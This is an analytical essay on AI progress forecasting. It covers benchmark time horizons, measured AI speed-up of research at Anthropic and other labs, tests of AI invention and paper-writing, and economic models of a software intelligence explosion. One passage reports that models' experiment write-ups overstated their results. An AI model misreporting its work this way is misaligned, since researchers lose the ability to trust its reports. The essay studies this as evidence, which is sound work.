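Naam's conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the real horizons would be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

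Other evidence from OpenAI supports the same conclusion. In an earlier OpenAI study of its coding agents, reported by The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Even if agents had succeeded at 80% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help. The success charts also leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

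But the 26.7 hours is an estimate from ECI scores, based on models with much shorter time horizons, and METR considers its own results unreliable above 16 hours. For Opus 4.6, Todd gives a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and only 1 hour at 80%. One hour is still five times as long as 12 minutes, and Opus 4.6 is an older model, but the gap is far smaller than 133x.

The best reply to Naam is that some real tasks are impossible for any model, because files are missing, the instructions are wrong or the goal changes halfway through. If 10% of tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's type of curve, with Todd's figures for Opus 4.6, that cuts the 80% horizon from an hour to 16 minutes. If 15% are impossible, the horizon falls to about 4 minutes. A modest number of impossible tasks could therefore produce most of the gap, even if the model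 is as good as its benchmark results suggest.

Naam has received objections about impossible tasks. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which he can't check because Anthropic has published much less data.

Hopeless tasks explain the slower growth less easily, because their share would have to rise. With a constant share, the real horizon would be shorter but would still grow at the benchmark rate. The share could rise if people give agents harder and vaguer work as the agents improve. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers did assign longer and more complex tasks between January and August 2026, and that success rates generally rose within several categories of difficulty. Naam's comparison of growth rates also covers only four months. The comparison is a good reason to doubt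 that a 27-hour horizon on a benchmark means 27 hours of unsupervised work, but weaker evidence that the benchmark trend itself is wrong.

A forecaster can therefore extend the faster trend for well-specified tasks, roughly 10x a year in time horizon, with some confidence that it isn't an artefact of one test. Extending it to open-ended work would be a guess. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In OpenAI's data, agents still rarely did high-level planning. These results show that models are weak at such work, but nobody has yet run the same tests on several generations of models, so we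 don't know how quickly they are improving.

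## How much is AI speeding up its own development?

Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have probably been improving about twice as fast as before, and AI help with research is probably the main reason. Both the size of the speed-up and its cause are uncertain, and Google found no significant speed-up in its own progress. Claims about AI-driven research are easy to misread because a company's staff can write far more code, and its researchers can get more done, while its models improve only slightly faster.

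### From faster coding to faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) estimated what this implies for research. He assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and combines it with the rest of the job through a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

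research output = (code)<sup>0.5</sup> × (other work)<sup>0.5</sup>

If a researcher produces twice as much code and the same amount of everything else, research output rises by a factor of 1.41.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Kwa cites a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that research speed is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. By this rule, if labour becomes 1.41 times as productive and compute for experiments stays the same, research becomes 1.21 times as fast.

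Algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 3 each year, and growth in training compute multiplies it by 5. Better algorithms therefore supply about 41% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, so making algorithmic progress 21% faster makes effective compute grow about 9% faster.

The table applies the same steps to Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. The last column works backwards from a doubling of overall progress.

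| | Code doubles | Code rises 8x | Overall progress doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code output | 2x | 8x | about 90x |
| Researchers' output | 1.4x | 2.8x | 9.6x |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | 1.2x | 1.8x | 3.5x |
| Speed of overall progress | 1.09x | 1.3x | 2x |

Nobody has reported a 90-fold increase in useful code. If AI has doubled overall progress at some company, it must be helping with much more than coding, or research must depend on code more than this calculation assumes.

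Cotra reaches similar figures from slightly different assumptions. She estimates that to double the pace of overall progress, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2x to 3x as fast, and researchers about 4x to 9x as productive. The required productivity keeps rising because each improvement is harder to find than the last, so she puts the productivity gain needed today at roughly 10x. This would be as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed, which would help far more than hiring ten times as many people.

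Kwa's step from code to research output is sturdier than it looks. He also tried a more general formula, in which σ measures how easily code can substitute for other work. If AI makes each hour of coding *g* times as productive, the increase in research output, *U*, and the increase in code, *M*, are

*U* = [0.5 *g*<sup>σ−1</sup> + 0.5]<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup> and *M* = *g*<sup>σ</sup> / *U*<sup>σ−1</sup>

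When *M* is 8, *U* stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for any σ from 0.5 to 2. If σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would leave them a lot of time for everything else. At σ = 0, where each piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most double, however fast coding became. Since it rose eightfold, either researchers have found good uses for much more code or a lot of the new code is worth very little.

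The second possibility is the main weakness of the estimate. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4x. Kwa then gets an uplift of 1.8x to 2.1x, using a version of the model in which AI helps less with important code. People may also write code because it has become fun, or build tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5x for help with coding alone, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

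### Surveys and trials

Researchers give higher numbers when asked how much AI helps them. Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 4x in March 2026, and Cotra cites informal reports of about 12x with the company's current internal models. In a wider survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3x as fast, but said the value of their work had increased by only 1.4x to 2x.

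People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Some of that error came from inexperience with the tools, which have since improved a lot. But METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

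A randomised trial would be better, but many developers no longer want to work without AI, so METR has trouble finding people for the comparison group. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR instead gave everyone AI, randomly assigning them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

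This is some of the best evidence that newer models help people more than older ones do, at least on a task with a single number to improve. But it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and inferring a company's overall progress from one task is as big a leap as inferring it from code.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that an outside group, rather than the company, should survey and interview the staff. METR did something close to this in autumn 2026.

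### METR inside Anthropic

METR published the result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October with a team equivalent to 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's longer list of what it examined, which also includes Anthropic's own analyses of AI speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

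METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only statistical noise. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure could arise because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later growth look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

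Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Among the evidence METR could not describe were estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the central conclusion. Even the full data might not settle the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

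METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic's own estimates had been moving in the same direction. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but still below 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x, with a higher true figure considered plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early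 warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in its amended stock-market filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It could not observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so it looked for other causes and judged how much they could explain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025, and that AI is the main reason progress has stayed fast since. The detailed reasons for the 80% estimate are redacted.

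There are other possible explanations. METR notes that the period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration. Anthropic may also have scaled up its reasoning training later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suggested. Its models now score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes recent growth harder to measure.

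The most developed objection is about compute for experiments, as distinct from compute for training finished models. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Counting that growth separately brings AI's share of the speed-up below 50%. Greenblatt's rule offers a rough illustration: if labour and compute for experiments rise by the same factor, labour supplies only 55% of the combined effect on a logarithmic scale. Applying that to METR's 80% gives 44%.

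Compute for experiments was already growing before October 2025, so only growth beyond the old pace can explain an acceleration. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still part of the cause. Tadepalli's lower share better indicates what would happen if a government or a shortage limited research compute, while METR's higher share is closer to the difference AI has made in practice. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities work before METR had reached a conclusion on it. However, the company has begun to share figures on three topics, including compute allocation, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

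The next table shows how fast progress would be with only AI's part of the speed-up, where 1x is the pace before October 2025.

| METR's estimate of the total speed-up | If 80% is due to AI | If 44% is due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.08x | 1.04x |
| 1.4x (models from all developers) | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 2.9x (highest alternative analysis) | 2.5x | 1.8x |

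Kwa's estimate of 2.5x for researchers provides a rough check. By the calculation at the start of this section, it would make overall progress about 1.27 times as fast, which fits the second row better than the third. But Kwa counted only help with coding, and his data come from the spring, when Anthropic had weaker models. Given this evidence, a speed-up from AI of between 1.3x and 1.7x seems most likely. That is a large change for one company, although it is smaller than the headline 2x.

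Before the assessment, some specialists expected much less. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026.

### Google and OpenAI

By contrast, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

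The measured rate of progress can stay the same even when AI writes much more code. In the first table, doubling code output speeds up overall progress by only about 9%, which an internal index could easily miss. Progress on Google's models might also have slowed without AI, because improvements get harder to find.

*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview published on 29 November. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October finding, since AI can contribute a lot to progress without changing its rate, and the situation may have changed in the weeks between. But an interview remark without figures is weaker evidence than an index that the company had tracked over time.

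In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the system card, OpenAI's 81-page document on the models' abilities and safety, doesn't mention this. Even if the saving was real, it would bring the next frontier model forward only if a shortage of researchers' time or chips was delaying that model. OpenAI's internal data on task lengths also don't settle how much AI is speeding up development overall, because they show agents taking on longer engineering tasks but rarely doing high-level planning.

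The evidence for a large speed-up still comes mainly from one company, Anthropic. It may be ahead of other companies in using AI for research, or METR may have looked at it in an unusually good year.

### AI as an inventor

Another approach is to ask AI systems to invent something and see how good the result is. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, was an early success. A language model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version. The system then gives the best versions back to the model, which proposes further changes.

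AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, two rounds of Strassen's algorithm, takes 49. This saves only 2% of the multiplications, though the result was impressive as mathematics. AlphaEvolve also found a 23% speedup for a kernel (a small program that performs one operation on a chip) that Google used to train its Gemini models. This cut total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of it. When effective compute grows 15x a year, a 1% saving equals a little over one day of progress.

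AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini models, so the saving it produced was a case of AI speeding up its own development. It would take hundreds of savings like this to move the trend by a year.

Later systems have used the same approach to improve training methods. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an automated system that turned language models' ideas into code and tested them on many chips in parallel. Its evolutionary search found a post-training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard reinforcement learning method. It also improved on the researchers' starting recipe for training a small language model.

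Search of this kind works well when a computer can score each attempt cheaply and small changes add up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test. Epoch AI chose a recent training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen the paper on it to find an innovation that worked as well. After running experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, and they already knew of the technique, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

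The comparison is harsh because the human technique worked well enough to be published, while most ideas that people try fail too. A fairer test would give several human researchers the same problem and budget. Epoch AI has also tried only one technique so far. But the models made little progress even with a clear score to improve, so the lack of a score can't be their only problem.

### Six days to write a paper

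Kirgis and colleagues also removed the score. They gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, further credits for experiments and full access to the web, but it couldn't look up the answers because the human papers weren't public. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

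Both agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and were confident that both should be rejected. They complained less about originality, which they scored 3 and 2 out of 4, than about unprincipled choices of data and experiments and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

The agents started with sensible ideas that closely resembled those of the human authors. They tested these ideas on small handmade or synthetic datasets and presented the failures as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They finished with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, even though their papers did not meet their own standards.

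The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, as Kirgis and colleagues had told them to. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text when they needed to design a better experiment.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or software probably doesn't explain them. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

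Anonymous peer review would avoid the graders' bias, and AI-written papers have passed it. But when NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process were run again. A company can also submit many papers and report only those accepted.

### Strong engineering, weak judgement

A model can build and run a complicated experiment but can't tell whether the experiment was worth running. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates AI development into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training runs, and research, which involves deciding what to do. Engineering is well suited to reinforcement learning because it gives quick, clear feedback, such as whether a program runs or crashes. AI systems' success rate on a benchmark of reproducing published results rose from about 20% in 2024 to near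 the maximum fifteen months later.

It may take months to learn whether abandoning one line of research for another was the right decision, and even then nobody knows how the alternative would have turned out. Training data on such decisions is scarce, and published papers don't help much because they usually describe the approach that worked and omit the ones the researchers gave up.

Weak judgement matters less when a person supplies it. In METR's trial with Fable 5, people worked alongside the model and could stop it from wasting hours on a bad idea. The agents of Kirgis and colleagues had nobody to do that. METR's findings at Anthropic fit this explanation. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers who used it still seemed to be making faster progress. (They also described "signs of life" that suggested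 such contributions might come soon.)

How much this kind of teamwork can speed up a project depends on how much of the work is judgement. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for engineering and four for deciding what to do and interpreting the results. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 weeks, about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant engineering would make it only 2.5 times as fast. For a larger speedup, AI would have to take over some of the judgement. Epoch AI has divided the work of a frontier company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI can automate each one. Repeating the ratings could show whether the human part is shrinking.

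Researchers can also get around the limit by spending less time choosing experiments and running more of them. When the engineering takes almost no work, trying ten ideas may be quicker than working out which is best. But each experiment still uses compute, so as the engineering gets easier, the pace of research depends more on how many chips a company can spare.

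## Could AI research accelerate without more chips?

If AI systems did all the research that improves AI, each improvement would in effect add researchers, and progress could keep speeding up on the same chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. It would happen only if the extra research capacity outweighed the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. Most estimates put AI close to the point where the two balance, with some on either side.

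### The feedback loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). An AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers make AI software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows despite the extra researcher.

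A standard equation from the economics of innovation puts this more generally:

*dA*/*dt* = *k* *R*<sup>m</sup> *A*<sup>1 − b</sup>

Here *A* is the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work AI systems can do on a given set of chips. *R* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent *m* captures duplicated work. If *m* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly repeat each other's work. The exponent *b* captures ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate:

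growth rate of *A* = *k* *R*<sup>m</sup> / *A*<sup>b</sup>

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as *A* rises. To keep growth steady, *R*<sup>m</sup> has to grow as fast as *A*<sup>b</sup>, so each doubling of research effort supports *m*/*b* doublings of software. The ratio *m*/*b* is called the returns to research.

If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same, software that is twice as good does twice as much research. *R* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*<sup>m − b</sup>. Growth accelerates if *m*/*b* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Each doubling of *A* takes 2<sup>b − m</sup> times as long as the one before.

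The table works through two cases with *m* = 1, assuming that the first doubling takes a month.

| | *b* = 0.8 | *b* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| Work needed for each doubling, relative to the last | 1.74x | 2.38x |
| Time needed for each doubling, relative to the last | 13% less | 19% more |
| Time to reach 32x (5 doublings) | 3.9 months | 7.3 months |
| Time to reach about 1,000x (10 doublings) | 5.8 months | 25 months |
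| Time to reach about a million (20 doublings) | 7.2 months | 14 years |
| Time to reach about a trillion (40 doublings) | 7.7 months | 450 years |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. With *b* = 0.8, the work needed for each doubling grows by less than the workforce does, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

The accelerating and slowing cases are hard to tell apart at first. After two doublings, the accelerating case is only about ten days ahead. The slowing case is also fast by ordinary standards, since software becomes 32 times better in a little over seven months before progress fades.

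### Why it would not run to infinity

In the accelerating case, the first doubling takes 1 month, the second 0.87 months, the third 0.76 months, and so on. The total never exceeds about 7.7 months, however many doublings there are, so in theory software becomes infinitely good before the end of the eighth month.

In reality, something would stop the acceleration first. The fortieth doubling would take about three hours, which is too short to train and test a new model. Forty doublings would also improve software by about 12 orders of magnitude, which is roughly all the room for improvement that Forethought estimates. Further research achieves nothing at that limit, so the returns to research must fall to zero there and would drop below 1 some way before. Regulation could slow progress much earlier.

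Training time is a less certain obstacle. A frontier training run can take months, but developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten it. In an example from Eth and Davidson, training becomes 30 times more efficient, and the developer makes the next run a third as long while still using the equivalent of ten times as much compute. They think retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

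### Are the returns above 1?

Researchers can use past human research to estimate the returns, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If both triple every year, the returns are 1.

Eth and Davidson rely most on Epoch AI's study of image recognition. Each time cumulative research effort doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times. The table shows this figure and Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields.

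| Field | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning and scheduling) | 1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the amount of practice needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle) | 3.5 |

A later estimate for language models is 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists it alongside its own estimate.

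Eth and Davidson think these figures understate the returns because they measure only efficiency. Better software also gives models new abilities, and improvements made after pre-training multiply the gains from pre-training. They guess that each of these effects could as much as double the returns, bringing them to about 1 to 4. But the historical gains came while researchers' compute for experiments was growing. Eth and Davidson lower their estimate to about 0.5 to 2 if the number of chips is fixed.

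Their argument therefore makes an explosion plausible but doesn't show that it is likely. Returns as high as 4 wouldn't be unusual for a technology. Davidson's earlier estimates for computer hardware were between 5 and 7, though he thinks they may be somewhat too high. The weak point is the correction for fixed chips, which is a judgement rather than a measurement and determines whether most of the range lies above or below 1.

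The correction may need to be larger. Much of the past gain came from methods, such as the Transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example of what this could mean. Suppose capability *C* depends on algorithms *A* and training compute *T* as follows:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Better algorithms then help only until *A* catches up with *T*. After that, even a brilliant automated researcher could achieve nothing without more chips.

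However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for any other kind. With a fixed number of chips, they would look for other kinds. Nobody knows how much they would find, because no frontier company has ever had to work that way. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models, and the lack of evidence about progress with a fixed number of chips seems to be the most important gap.

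### How large and how fast?

Returns above 1 would make progress accelerate, but the acceleration could be too gentle to matter much or end quickly. Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated the size of the effect in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

Davidson and Houlden start from the point when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much research labour, but compute for experiments stays the same and copies working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. In their equation, the extra copies give a 2.8x speed-up and the faster thinking gives 5.5x, or about 15x together. Surveys of AI researchers, by them and others, imply between 10x and 28x. They estimate 2x to 32x, with a median of 8x, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest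 improvements.

For the returns to research, they start from the image-recognition estimate and adjust it five times.

| Adjustment | Returns after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pre-training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to explore | 1.7 |
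| Returns get worse as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the starting one only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. Without the first correction, which relies on small experiments and studies of human productivity, the result would be about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden use a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, which seems right. They also assume that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, with returns falling steadily to zero as it does.

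The simulations measure results in years of AI progress at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software and half to compute, so software alone has to advance by six years' worth to match three years of progress in both.

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

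Three years of progress is about the difference between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT, or between that version and o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI. Including the time needed to retrain models barely changes these percentages.

With the median value for every input, Davidson and Houlden's equations give about 26 doublings of software in the first year, equal to 3.2 years of overall progress. Software doubles every 11 days at first. The doubling time falls to just under 10 days, then lengthens as the returns drop below 1. If software progress had stayed at eight times its old pace all year, the total would have been four years of overall progress. In the median case, most of the gain therefore comes from the initial speed-up rather than the feedback loop, and the result looks more like a temporary increase in pace than a self-sustaining acceleration.

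The acceleration is so gentle partly because *m* is low. It was 1 in the two earlier cases, but Davidson and Houlden's median is 0.3, after allowing for duplicated work and for the share of progress that depends on compute. With *m* at 0.3 and returns of 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. The returns determine whether progress speeds up or slows down, and *m* affects how sharply.

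These simulations leave out several things that could make the change larger, including growth in compute and discoveries that replace current methods. They also start from full automation, which AI systems had not reached in late 2026. The 57% is therefore the chance of a large burst if AI takes over all the research and people don't deliberately slow it down.

### Do better experiments need more chips?

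The main objection to a software explosion is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that a thousand people used to share would each have very little compute for experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Labour and compute can easily replace each other if σ is above 1, but each is of limited use without the other if it is below 1. The table gives their conditions for an intelligence explosion in the notation used above.

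| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | *m* is greater than *b* |
| σ equal to 1 | *m* × labour's share of research is greater than *b* |
| σ below 1 | *b* is below zero, so ideas get easier to find |

In the middle row's case, an acceleration can become a slowdown. Greenblatt's rule from the previous section assumes that σ is 1 and gives labour a share of 0.55. With *m* = 1 and *b* = 0.8, that share is less than *b*, so each doubling of software takes 19% longer than the last. If compute didn't matter, each doubling would take 13% less time than the last.

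The last row is much stricter. If ideas got easier to find, human researchers alone could already have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

To estimate σ, they looked at how much compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per employee as wages and the price of compute changed between 2014 and 2024. Their first estimate was 2.58. This means that when compute became 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee, so compute and labour seemed to be good substitutes.

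The second estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The only change from the first estimate was to count experiments at the scale of the largest current models instead of raw compute.

The two results differ because, relative to a researcher's time, the price of compute fell while the price of an experiment rose. Compute became much cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as buyers do when they can easily switch to the cheaper option. But the largest models grew so quickly that a single experiment at their scale became more expensive. If compute is counted in experiments, companies spent a growing share on something whose price was rising, which suggests that they couldn't do without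 it.

The data are too limited to show which view is right. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and no direct figures for research compute. They assume it was always a third as large as training compute. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 was split about 90% to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A constant error in this ratio wouldn't affect the estimates, because the method uses only changes over time. If the ratio changed a lot, however, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second. Still, if raw compute were all that mattered, adjusting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the first estimate, but the adjustment changed it completely.

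Both extremes seem unlikely. Values of σ a little below 1 would rule out an endless acceleration but could still allow a large burst. If compute accounts for 45% of research at the present mix of inputs, unlimited AI labour can raise research effort by a factor of at most

(1/0.45)<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

The maximum is 2.2x if the elasticity, σ, is 0.5 and 24x if it is 0.8. A forecaster therefore needs to know how far below 1 the elasticity is, but current data are much too weak to show that.

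Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the shortage. AI researchers could check experiments for mistakes before running them and stop them as soon as the result was clear. They could also work on prompting and on the software around a model, which takes little compute. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute that any given experiment needs. If a model the size of GPT-3 could train on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments on it. Whitfill and Wu point out that these savings don't help with frontier experiments, because better algorithms also raise the effective compute in a frontier model.

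The most promising way around the shortage is to run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Extrapolation works well for predicting how a known method will scale, but it is less reliable for new methods, as the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues showed. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would also have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

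### Two kinds of progress

Software can improve by letting AI run on less compute or by making it able to do new things. The basic equation treats both as additions to a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

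His own model splits research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. People do the rest. Total research capacity can't exceed either of two limits:

*L* / (1 − α)<sup>1/(1 − σ)</sup> and *L* + *X*

*L* is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *X* is the number of researchers the AI systems are equivalent to. The parameter σ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another, and Tadepalli's central value for it is 0.61.

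If a company had 1,000 researchers and AI systems that could do half the research tasks, its research capacity would stay just under six times the original level even with unlimited efficiency, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, this limit would rise to about 370 times. But if the company's chips could run only enough AI systems to equal 1,000 extra researchers, capacity would at most double, because greater capability spreads the same computing power over more tasks without adding workers.

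Tadepalli therefore calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability. Progress accelerates in the long run only if both are above 1.

He estimates that the compute needed for a given task falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while research staff at the leading companies grows by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is 1.07.

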